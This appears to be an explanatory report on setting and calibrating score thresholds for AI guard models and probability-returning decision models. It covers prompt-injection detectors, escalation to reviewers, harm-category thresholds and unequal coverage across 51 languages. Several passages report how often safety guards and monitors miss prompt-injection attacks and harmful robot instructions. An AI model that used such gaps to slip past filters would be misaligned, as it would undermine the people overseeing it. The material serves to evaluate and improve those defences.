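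Escalating requests to a reviewer adds a second threshold. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative penalties of 1 for a wrong block, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. If the reviewer were always right, the system should allow requests whose probability of being harmful is below 0.005, block those above 0.5 and escalate the rest.

These calculations are wrong if the scores are miscalibrated. Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.01 to 1,000 requests, and 100 of them are harmful. With a threshold of 0.02, the guard allows all 1,000, for a total loss of 4,900, when blocking them all would have resulted in a loss of only 900.

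Lan and colleagues found errors of this kind in Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small guard model that detects prompt injection. In these attacks, someone plants text in a document or web page to redirect an AI system. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger version of the model missed 93% of 41,981 attacks. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.0107, so at least 46% of them scored below 0.02. A threshold of 0.02 would therefore still have missed at least about 18,000 attacks.

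Temperature scaling raised the average score of the missed attacks to 0.29, but the guard still missed all of them at a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also blocked harmless inputs with similar scores. At a threshold that blocked only 1% of harmless inputs, the guard caught 1.2% of attacks.

### Nine guard models in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks. Six can judge both users' requests and a chatbot's outputs, and three judge only outputs. The table gives average expected calibration error (ECE) before any correction, after temperature scaling (TS), and after contextual calibration (CC, explained below).

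| Guard model | Requests | Requests, TS | Requests, CC | Outputs | Outputs, TS | Outputs, CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
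| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| HarmBench-Llama | | | | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | | | | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | | | | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

The guards were generally overconfident, and their calibration varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE for requests ranged from 4.4% on one benchmark to 33.8% on another. For adversarial requests, the guards' request scores were generally less well calibrated than their output scores.

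Calibration also depended on which model had written the output. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each of the ten models wrote only a share of the replies in one dataset. Still, an operator who replaces the chatbot but keeps the same output filter should recheck the filter's threshold.

Temperature scaling helped more with outputs, where it lowered average ECE for eight of the nine guards, but never by more than 3.3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. *Safety-Flag* achieved much larger reductions by fitting on the same mix of data it tested on. It used general-purpose models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a correction works best when the fitting data resemble the live traffic.

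Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It divides each guard's "safe" and "unsafe" scores by the probabilities the guard gave those labels on a blank input. For example, Llama Guard 3 rated a blank request 90.5% likely to be safe and 9.5% likely to be unsafe. If it rates a real request 80% safe and 20% unsafe, the division gives 0.80/0.905 = 0.88 and 0.20/0.095 = 2.11, which rescale to 30% safe and 70% unsafe. Blocking at an unsafe score of 0.5 after calibration is the same as blocking at 0.095 before it.

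For requests, this method lowered average ECE for five of the six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's sharply. For outputs, it raised average ECE for seven of the nine guards. Even where the average improved, a single correction did not suit every type of request. Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 33.4% to 26.3% on the Aegis benchmark but rose from 13.9% to 28.3% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

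Some output scores reflected the user's request as well as the chatbot's reply, which they were meant to rate. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reply with a blank, Llama Guard 3 rated it 16% likely to be safe after a harmful request and 63% after a harmless one. An output filter that behaves like this may block a chatbot's correct refusal of a harmful request.

### Newer guard models

Guard models from 2025 and 2026 are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE across seven benchmarks of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7% for its successor, Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard's three sizes had an ECE of 13.8% to 16.6%. Larger models were not always better calibrated, since ShieldGemma had an ECE of 16.1% with 27 billion parameters and 11.9% with 9 billion.

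The two Llama Guards differed more in log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the guard assigned to the right label. This measure penalises near-certain errors heavily. If the guard assigns the right label a probability of 0.001, the loss on that example is 6.9. Log loss was 0.47 for Llama Guard 3 and 1.69 for Llama Guard 4, which suggests that the newer guard made more near-certain errors.

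A guard that reasons before deciding can leave the operator with no threshold to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly zero or one. When limited to wrongly blocking 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

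### The same threshold on different traffic

If harm scores were calibrated, allowing only items that score below 0.15 would keep the harmful share of allowed items at or below 15%. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested this in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, using the smallest Qwen3Guard model on two sets of moderation prompts (WildGuardMix and Aegis) and one set of prompt injections (S-Labs). They then used labelled examples from each dataset to certify a separate threshold for it, with at most a 10% chance of certifying one that broke the 15% limit.

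| Dataset | AUROC | Harmful share of allowed items, threshold 0.15 | Harmless items allowed, threshold 0.15 | Harmful share of allowed items, certified threshold | Harmless items allowed, certified threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.950 | 10.8% | 94.3% | 11.4% | 95.1% |
| Aegis | 0.929 | 38.4% | 93.2% | 11.5% | 60.7% |
| S-Labs | 0.968 | 47.8% | 100.0% | 13.5% | 93.1% |

The S-Labs results are strong evidence for separate thresholds. At a threshold of 0.15, the guard let through about nine in ten attacks, although it ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly. A new threshold fixed most of the problem and wrongly blocked only 7% of harmless inputs. On Aegis, however, changing the threshold made the guard block 39% of harmless prompts.

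A threshold of 0.15 was too strict for the decision model Jev on WildGuardMix and too lax on Aegis. On WildGuardMix, it allowed 69% of harmless prompts, while the certified threshold allowed 97%. On Aegis, 20.8% of the prompts it allowed were harmful. A single threshold strict enough for Aegis would have blocked even more of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix.

Messoudi and Mansar tested six risk limits, from 5% to 50%, on 47 combinations of model and dataset, which included document filtering as well as safety filtering. When the limit itself was used as the threshold, the risk exceeded the limit in 42% of the cases with a measurable result, compared with 7.8% for certified thresholds. But certification failed to produce a threshold in 129 of the 282 attempts, which in a safety filter means blocking everything. At the 5% limit, it succeeded for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

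Fine-tuning on about 10,000 labelled examples helped a small open decision model called Kev. At the 15% limit, Kev had a certified threshold on one of the six datasets before fine-tuning and on all six afterwards.

Even two collections of ordinary chat can need different thresholds. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat. Keeping false alarms at 1% on LMSYS-Chat required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages.

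In other cases, a new threshold is not enough. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards on instructions to robots, after resetting each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most two of 71 harmless instructions. Between 50% and 90% of the runs with implied harm still got past every guard and ended with the robot completing the task. The guards could catch more of these runs only with a much higher rate of false alarms. The exact rates are uncertain because one or two harmless instructions determined each threshold.

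### Escalating uncertain requests

Escalation helps only if the guard is uncertain about the requests it would otherwise misjudge and the reviewer judges them well. Lan and colleagues tested three guards, Jev and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. The miss rate fell to 1% only when the guards escalated about 92% of inputs, and the system then blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. Temperature scaling did not change these results for Prompt Guard.

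The reviewer caused many of the wrong blocks. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to miss as few attacks as possible, and it blocked 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the examples used to set that threshold. Each review also took about 3.9 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for Prompt Guard.

These results don't show how much ordinary traffic a system would have to escalate, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. Under the study's scoring, escalation incurred a penalty of about 1.35 to 1.39 per input, while blocking everything would have incurred only 0.12 because so few inputs were harmless.

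*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) found similar problems with selective automation, in which a system acts on its confident decisions and escalates the rest. The tasks included releasing payments and containing security incidents. The paper set its error target in advance, but even after calibration, the system missed the target on both parts of the test. The decisions it accepted included security errors made with high confidence.

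### Why rare harms need their own error rate

Most requests to a public chatbot are harmless, so a filter's overall error rate is a poor measure of how well it handles the harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. The table compares having no filter with a filter that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong block and 49 for each miss.

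| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0 | 999 |
| Overall error rate | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Total cost | 4,900 | 1,244 |

Using the filter produces ten times as many errors as using no filter, but costs about a quarter as much. Using no filter would also meet a 1% limit on selective error, because only 0.1% of the allowed requests are harmful. The limit has to apply instead to the miss rate, which is 100% without the filter and 5% with it.

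Wrong blocks add up just as quickly. If the filter wrongly blocked 5% of harmless requests, its total cost would be 5,240, which is worse than having no filter. *Safety-Flag* gives a formula for this trade-off, where π is the share of requests that are harmful and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrong block:

cost per request = (1 − π) × wrong-block rate + π × λ × miss rate

With π = 0.001 and λ = 49, all nine general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* would be worse than no filter, because each wrongly flagged at least 5.7% of harmless items. These rates should be lower on ordinary traffic, since many of the benchmark's harmless items resemble harmful ones. An operator could also choose a threshold that flags fewer items.

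A score calibrated on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful is also far too high for live traffic where one in 1,000 is. If harmful requests are similar in both settings, and harmless ones are too, the odds of harm at any given score are 999 times lower in live traffic. A benchmark score of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of 0.001, and a request needs a benchmark score of about 0.95 to reach a real probability of 0.02. An operator who applied the threshold of 0.02 to the benchmark scores would block far too many requests.

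A random sample of 10,000 requests would include only about ten harmful ones, too few to measure the miss rate well. The operator needs a separate collection of harmful examples, ideally weighted by severity, to measure misses, and a sample of ordinary traffic to measure wrong blocks.

### Thresholds for each harm category

Some harms are worse to miss than others, so the blocking rule uses different thresholds for them. If a wrong block has a loss of 1, and a miss has a loss of 49 for self-harm instructions and 4 for insults, the thresholds are 0.02 for self-harm instructions and 0.20 for insults.

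Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* lets developers set a threshold for each of 11 categories. One example uses 0.1 for sexual content and 0.3 for attempts to bypass safety rules. Mistral chose its default thresholds based on how they performed on an internal test set. As evidence, it published the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which summarises ranking across all thresholds but doesn't show which one to use.

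Thresholds that each seem acceptable alone can together block too many harmless requests, because a request is blocked if it crosses any of them. If each of 11 categories independently flagged 1% of harmless requests, the filter would wrongly block about 10% of them. The figure would be lower if the categories tended to flag the same requests.

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a score for each of 13 categories and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve by category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of this gap may reflect how common each harm was in the test data, because the measure tends to be lower for rare categories. The evaluations date from September 2024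 and include no thresholds or calibration figures.

OpenAI's advice on reusing thresholds has changed. In 2024, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* described the new scores as probabilities, which should let thresholds work similarly with later models. In its current guide, OpenAI warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as the model changes.

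Microsoft's content filter uses severity levels of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which rate how bad the content is, not how likely it is to be harmful. Choosing a level is therefore mainly a policy decision. The default for text models is medium in all four harm categories, but Microsoft suggests trying other levels by category after confirming a false alarm or a miss.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives no general estimate of accuracy and tells customers to test on their own data, because results depend on how the models are used. Microsoft has trained and tested the models in eight languages, which don't include Swahili. None of these providers' documents compares separate thresholds with a shared one, so the providers base their advice on differences in use and policy rather than on measured gains.

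Lowering the threshold may not help a guard catch harms that its policy leaves out. In *Safety-Flag*, ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples per category, which is enough to find large errors but too few to show that the miss rate is low. Even if all 50 were harmful and the filter caught every one, the true miss rate could be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

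## One threshold in 51 languages

Document questions, code requests and safety decisions can arrive in any language, so a threshold set for one type of task may apply to dozens of languages. Decision models, which several companies began selling in the autumn of 2026, make it easy to set one without testing it in each language.

### Interfaces that return probabilities

A decision model gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI, a start-up in San Francisco, released the first commercial one, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile of the company, developers can ask Jev to choose from named options, rate an input against a rubric or estimate the probability that a statement is true. In one example, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether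 the customer is eligible. TypeSafe aims to train Jev so that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

OpenAI soon followed with its Decisions API. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the beta came out on 6 October and the general release on 22 October, when the limit rose from 200 to 400 questions per request. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes similar uses: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options, and scoring text or images against a rubric. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI says in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) that the API is up to ten times as fast as the same model in the company's general-purpose interface. Microsoft and Perplexity offer decision models too.

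In *Release*, Willison (2026) describes sending the Decisions API a photograph of two pelicans and asking whether it contained any mammals. The response contained only two labels and a single probability, 0.0. OpenAI charged 10 cents per million input tokens and TypeSafe charged 4.2 cents, and neither charged for output.

*Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) attributes the format's popularity with developers to its fixed fields, which software can read without interpreting free text. Developers also don't have to combine token probabilities, sample repeated answers or train a probe to get a confidence score. They can set a threshold with one line of code that acts on the top option if its probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise sends the request to a person. That threshold applies to every user unless developers add a rule for languages.

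### A test planned in advance

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested this arrangement on MASSIVE, a set of short English requests to a digital assistant and their translations into 50 other languages. The question was which of 59 actions the user wanted, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The question and options stayed in English whatever the language of the request, as they would if a developer wrote them once for all users.

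The researchers sent 1,000 requests in all 51 languages to each of three decision models: gpt-6-luna (through the beta version of OpenAI's Decisions API), Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. The threshold was 0.9. The table shows three versions of one request, with gpt-6-luna's probability for the top option, which was correct each time.

| Request | Language | Probability | Reaches the threshold |
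|---|---|---|---|
| hey siri what's the time | English | 0.98 | Yes, so the system answers |
| hey siri saa ngapi | Swahili | 0.52 | No, so a person handles it |
| heh siri jam pira | Javanese | 0.30 | No, so a person handles it |

Before sending any of the 153,000 requests, Yao and colleagues wrote an analysis plan that fixed the sample, the threshold, the three models and one main test for each model. Only those main tests are confirmatory. The plan also listed secondary measures, including coverage and expected calibration error (ECE), but set no pass mark for them. All the other analyses are exploratory. Some use the same requests, and others use a separate set of 150 MASSIVE requests and 300 sentence pairs from XNLI. The researchers did not correct for the number of exploratory analyses, so a surprising result among them is more likely to be due to chance.

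### Correct answers sent to a person

The main test measured the paired handling gap. For each language, Yao and colleagues took only the requests that the model classified correctly in both that language and English. They then compared how often the system answered each version automatically:

gap for a language = share answered in English − share answered in that language

The paired handling gap is the average over the 50 other languages, and it leaves out every request the model got wrong in either language. Comparing plain coverage would mix two effects, because a model that makes more mistakes in Swahili should also defer more Swahili requests.

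| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired handling gap, in points | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Selective error, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Correct but deferred, English | 22% | 16% | 13% |
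| Correct but deferred, Swahili | 32% | 33% | 24% |

For all three models, the gap was too large to be due to chance, and it favoured English in all 150 combinations of model and language. The gap varied widely by language, from about 2 points for Japanese and Russian to 37 for Javanese on gpt-6-luna. The languages with the largest gaps also differed between models. For example, Tamil had a gap of 39 points on Microsoft-Decision-1 but 11 on Perplexity Decider.

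With the global threshold, selective error stayed below 10% in every language in these tests, as it should at a threshold of 0.9 if scores are accurate. An operator who looked only at wrong answers that the system gave would find little to correct.

The main problem was correct answers that the system withheld. Their share of all requests follows from three familiar quantities:

correct but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

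On gpt-6-luna, Swahili had an accuracy of 66%, coverage of 36% and selective error of 5.8%. About 32% of Swahili requests (66% − 36% × 0.942) therefore went to a person even though the model had chosen the right option. Swahili speakers would get less automation than English speakers and perhaps wait longer. Yao and colleagues did not measure waiting times or the cost of human review.

The same threshold failed in the opposite way on XNLI's sentence pairs, where gpt-6-luna had a selective error of 11% in English and 29% in Urdu. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) also reports that a threshold fitted to 5% error in English gave more errors on XNLI, even in German and French. The finding that answered requests are rarely wrong on MASSIVE therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

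### Why ECE missed the gap

On gpt-6-luna, every language's ECE was within 1.8 percentage points of English's 4.0%, and none of the differences was statistically detectable. But coverage was detectably lower than in English for 45 of the 50 other languages, by up to 32 points.

ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so it stays low if both fall together. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.95 or 0.55, and answers with those scores are right 95% and 55% of the time, respectively. If 60% of its English answers but only 30% of its Javanese answers get the higher score, accuracy is 79% in English and 67% in Javanese, and ECE is zero in both. But a threshold of 0.9 would give coverage of 60% in English and 30% in Javanese, close to the real figures of 59% and 27%.

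On the other two models, ECE showed part of the problem. On Microsoft-Decision-1, ECE was detectably higher than in English for one language, while coverage was detectably lower for 44. On Perplexity Decider, ECE was detectably higher for six languages and coverage detectably lower for 47. *Zuse* (2026) tests a family of decision models in 27 European languages. It reports that miscalibration depended on the task and finds no detectable effect of language on parallel items. That result is compatible with a large coverage gap, because two languages can be equally well calibrated and still have very different shares of high scores.

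The example also shows that the paired handling gap doesn't prove the scores are biased. When a request arrives, the operator can't tell whether an answer scored at 0.55 is correct, only that such answers are wrong 45% of the time, so deferring it may be sensible. To allow for differences in accuracy, Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if 75% of answers were correct in every language. English still led the average of the other languages by 6.9 to 9.0 points. This planned comparison adjusts for some languages having fewer correct answers, but not for lower confidence in the correct ones. The gap probably reflects weaker understanding of some languages as well as any error in the scores, both of which reduce the share of requests handled automatically when a threshold is applied.

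Choosing 0.9 as the threshold affects the size of the gap but not its direction. In the exploratory sample, gpt-6-luna's coverage in English exceeded the average for the other languages by 6 points at a threshold of 0.7, 9 at 0.8, 12 at 0.9 and 15 at 0.95.

### Translated requests and native ones

Every MASSIVE request was originally written in English, which might give English an unfair advantage. The translations may be less natural than the originals. The dataset has also been public since 2022, so the English versions may be more common in the models' training data.

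Yao and colleagues therefore ran an exploratory test on InjongoIntent, a set of requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages. For 622 of these requests, the English version was a human translation. The gap in favour of English was even larger, at 28.5 points on gpt-6-luna, 33.4 on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 25.0 on Perplexity Decider, so translation from English can't be the whole explanation. With only 31 to 40 requests per language, the test was too small to rank the languages, and it gives little evidence about natively written requests in languages such as Tamil or Welsh.

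Another possible cause is that the question is in English while the request is in another language. The researchers used other language models to translate the question and the option descriptions into the language of each request. On gpt-6-luna, this raised the paired handling gap from 8.3 to 18.1 points in the exploratory sample. Coverage fell from 56% to 27% in Japanese and from 53% to 27% in simplified Chinese, but rose from 46% to 55% in Urdu. Accuracy changed by no more than 5 points in any language. On the other two models, the gap changed by less than 3 points. An operator who translates the question may need to refit the thresholds, even if accuracy hardly changes.

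Coverage can be similar across languages. XLM-RoBERTa, a small classifier that a developer had fine-tuned on MASSIVE examples in all 51 languages, had a paired handling gap of only 1.8 points. It answered 91% of English requests at the 0.9 threshold. But its selective error reached 13.9% in Khmer, while none of the three decision models exceeded 8.2% in any language. The classifier also differed from those models in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training in every language.

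### Equal error or equal coverage

In an exploratory analysis of the 1,000 requests, Yao and colleagues tried fitting a separate threshold for each language as a remedy. They used half of the requests to find the lowest threshold that kept selective error within 5% in each language, then applied it to the other half. Over 200 random splits, selective error averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, close to the target.

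English still had much higher coverage. The table compares the results with those of the global threshold. The averages for other languages at 0.9 come from the study's coverage figures for each language.

| Model | English, threshold 0.9 | Other languages, threshold 0.9 | English, own threshold | Other languages, own thresholds | English lead, own thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 48% | 57.8% | 40.5% | 17.3 points |
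| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 61% | 81.1% | 63.1% | 18.0 points |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 67% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 18.9 points |

Separate thresholds increased English's lead in coverage for all three models. On Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, the English error rate at a threshold of 0.9 was only 3.6%, so the English threshold could be lowered, which raised English coverage by 6 to 9 points. The other languages gained little on average, and some lost coverage because their error rates had been above 5%. On gpt-6-luna, Javanese coverage fell from 27% to about 10%.

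The thresholds worked as intended, setting a different point on each language's risk-coverage curve. But they couldn't change the curves themselves, and the model separates right answers from wrong ones better in English than in most of the other languages.

An operator could instead lower the thresholds in weaker languages until coverage was equal, but the error rates would then differ. In the exploratory samples, when gpt-6-luna answered half of the requests in every language, selective error on MASSIVE was 0% in English and up to 9% in Albanian. On XNLI, it was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu. Urdu speakers would have the same share of their requests answered automatically as English speakers, but those answers would be wrong more than three times as often. In general, no set of thresholds can equalize both coverage and error across languages when the curves differ.

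A related conflict arises in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of options large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that making this rate equal across groups is in tension with giving every group sets of equal size. If a model is less certain in one language, its sets in that language must include more options to contain the right one as often. Larger sets are less useful to a system that acts only when the set contains a single option.

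Yao and colleagues found this pattern when they applied conformal prediction to gpt-6-luna. With one threshold for all languages, the prediction sets contained the right option less than 90% of the time in 16 of the 51 languages. Separate thresholds brought every language to at least 91%. But they also widened the gap between English and the lowest language in how often a set had only one option, from 30 to 51 points in English's favor. Part of the increase came from OpenAI rounding probabilities to two decimal places. With another way of building the sets, the gap widened only from 30 to 35 points.

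The operator therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters. If the scores are accurate, and an error does the same harm in every language and so does a deferral, Chow's rule gives one threshold for all languages, which need not produce either kind of equality. A limit on error in each language protects users from wrong actions, while a minimum level of coverage protects them from long waits. If no threshold keeps both error and coverage acceptable in a language, the operator needs better scores or a more accurate model.

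### Translating requests into English

Translating the request before the decision model reads it can change the curve itself. In another exploratory analysis, Yao and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to translate all 50,000 non-English requests into English. They left the decision models and the 0.9 threshold unchanged.

The paired handling gap fell to 0.8 points on gpt-6-luna, 1.0 on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 1.4 on Perplexity Decider. On gpt-6-luna, coverage rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese, which made coverage in both languages almost the same as in English. Khmer now had the lowest coverage on all three models, at 45% to 60%.

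The test might have favoured translation, since translating a MASSIVE request back into English can recover the original. About 18% of the translations matched the original, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Excluding those translations, the gap was still only 1.1 to 1.7 points. In the half of the translations that least resembled the originals, it was 0.9 to 2.7 points.

Translation helped less when each language had its own threshold set for 5% error. English then led by 13.7 points on gpt-6-luna, 6.7 on Microsoft-Decision-1 and 10.8 on Perplexity Decider. On gpt-6-luna, the gain in average coverage for the other languages was too small to distinguish from chance.

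The benefit is probably smaller because the decision model receives only the English text. If the translator misreads a Khmer request, it may still produce a clear English sentence, which the decision model classifies with high confidence. After translation, Swahili selective error at the 0.9 threshold rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity Decider, but fell from 5.2% to 4.8% on Microsoft-Decision-1.

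Translation needs no labelled examples to set up, but it adds a model call to every request that isn't in English. Operators who use it should measure errors on the translated requests, because a threshold fitted on the originals may let through too many errors. The study included only one translator, so others may leave larger gaps or introduce more errors.

### Thresholds fitted on small samples

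Separate thresholds can also miss their error limit, especially when the operator has few labels. Yao and colleagues divided their 150 exploratory MASSIVE requests into 83 for choosing thresholds and 67 for testing them. The error rate exceeded the 5% limit in 12 of the 51 languages when every language used the threshold fitted on English, 0.74, and in 17 when each language had its own threshold.

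This apparent evidence against separate thresholds comes from a single split of the data. In a repeat of the comparison over 200 random splits, the English threshold exceeded the limit in 69% of cases and the separate thresholds in 47%. Separate thresholds were therefore better on average but still unreliable.

Most of the 17 failures were also too small to be convincing. In Turkish, the system made 3 errors in 56 answers, or 5.4%, and one fewer error would have put it within the limit. Only Norwegian, with 9 errors in 58 answers, had an error rate clearly above 5%.

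In the 150-request sample, a threshold of 0.52 appeared to be enough to keep gpt-6-luna's English errors within 5%. In the other 1,000 requests, even a threshold of 0.9 gave an English error rate of 5.1%. An operator who relied on the smaller sample would have set the threshold far too low.

More labels make the estimated error rate more precise, but a threshold fitted exactly to the error limit will still often exceed it slightly on new requests. With 500 labels per language, the separate thresholds still exceeded 5% error in about half of the cases. The operator therefore needs a margin.

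Yao and colleagues certified a threshold only if a test showed, with 90% confidence, that its true selective error was at most 5%. If no threshold passed, the system deferred every request. The table shows how often a threshold passed in 200 random samples for each language.

| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
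| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Collecting 300 labels in each of 51 languages means labelling 15,300 requests, and the test would still accept no threshold for many of the languages. With 500 labels on Perplexity Decider, the test always accepted a threshold for English but only 12% of the time for Khmer. If each failed test counts as answering no requests, the certified system answered 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages. On gpt-6-luna, it answered only 24% in English and 6% in the others, compared with 59% and 48% at the uncertified threshold of 0.9.

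## An English threshold reused in other languages

An operator that can't afford to label hundreds of examples in every language could fit one threshold on English examples and reuse it for the other languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They used decision models, the kind Yao and colleagues had tested at a fixed threshold of 0.9.

Researchers tested 25 of the 27 top-ranked open models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and most build on either Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8. Each model answered 36,920 questions covering 17 types of task in 14 languages. To compare languages, the researchers used only questions that had versions in different languages, with 1,880 items in English and 23,746 across the other 13 languages.

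### Confidence that falls half as far as accuracy

All 25 models were less accurate in every other language than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. Average confidence in English exceeded accuracy by 0.4 points, so most of the overconfidence in other languages was not present in English. Overconfidence was higher than in English in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

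For each model, Du and colleagues then found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. The table gives results for seven of the 13 languages, averaged over the models. The last column shows the coverage left after fitting a new threshold that restores 95% accuracy in each language.

| Language | Change in accuracy, points | Change in confidence, points | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
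|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% | 61.5% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% | 66.7% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% | 72.2% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% | 72.0% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% | 79.9% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% | 73.4% |

About 86% of answers to the English versions of the Tamil items passed the English threshold, compared with 80% of answers to the Tamil versions. Per 1,000 requests in each language, about 860 English answers passed, including 43 errors, and 800 Tamil answers passed, including 80 errors. An operator who monitored only coverage would see a modest drop in Tamil but miss that the number of accepted wrong answers had nearly doubled.

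When the researchers fitted each threshold on half of the items and tested it on the other half, accepted answers were still more accurate in English (94.9%) than in the other languages (92.5%), so overfitting to the English items doesn't explain the difference.

### Tasks where confidence lags

How closely confidence tracked accuracy also depended on the type of task. In reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and common-sense questions, both fell by the same amount.

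| Category | Change in accuracy, points | Change in confidence, points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Knowledge | −6.5 | −3.3 |
| Inference | −5.8 | −2.2 |
| Safety | −4.3 | −1.3 |

Overconfidence grew most for safety questions in Swahili, by 11.6 points, followed by knowledge questions in Tamil, by 8.4 points. A safety filter that relies on an English threshold would therefore be least reliable in one of the areas where errors could do the most harm. These two figures are less certain than the averages because each benchmark had at most 100 items per language and all 25 models answered the same items.

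The drop in accuracy varied even more between individual tests than between categories. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points on XNLI's sentence pairs, but by only 0.1 points on a test of identifying a text's topic. A single Tamil threshold would be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others, so each combination of language and task may need its own threshold.

### The price of a new threshold

Du and colleagues also measured how many labelled examples an operator would need to fit a new threshold for each language. Accepted answers on held-out items averaged 93.7% accuracy with 50 examples, 94.7% with 200, and 94.9% with 500.

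Labelled examples helped most in the weaker languages. In Tamil, 50 examples raised accuracy from 90.0% to 93.4%. In Malay, accuracy was 93.8% both with 50 examples and with the English threshold alone, and in German the improvement was only 0.2 points. An operator with a small labelling budget would do better to spend it on Tamil and Swahili than to divide it equally among the languages.

These figures are averages over 200 random samples and 25 models, and many individual thresholds still missed the target, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

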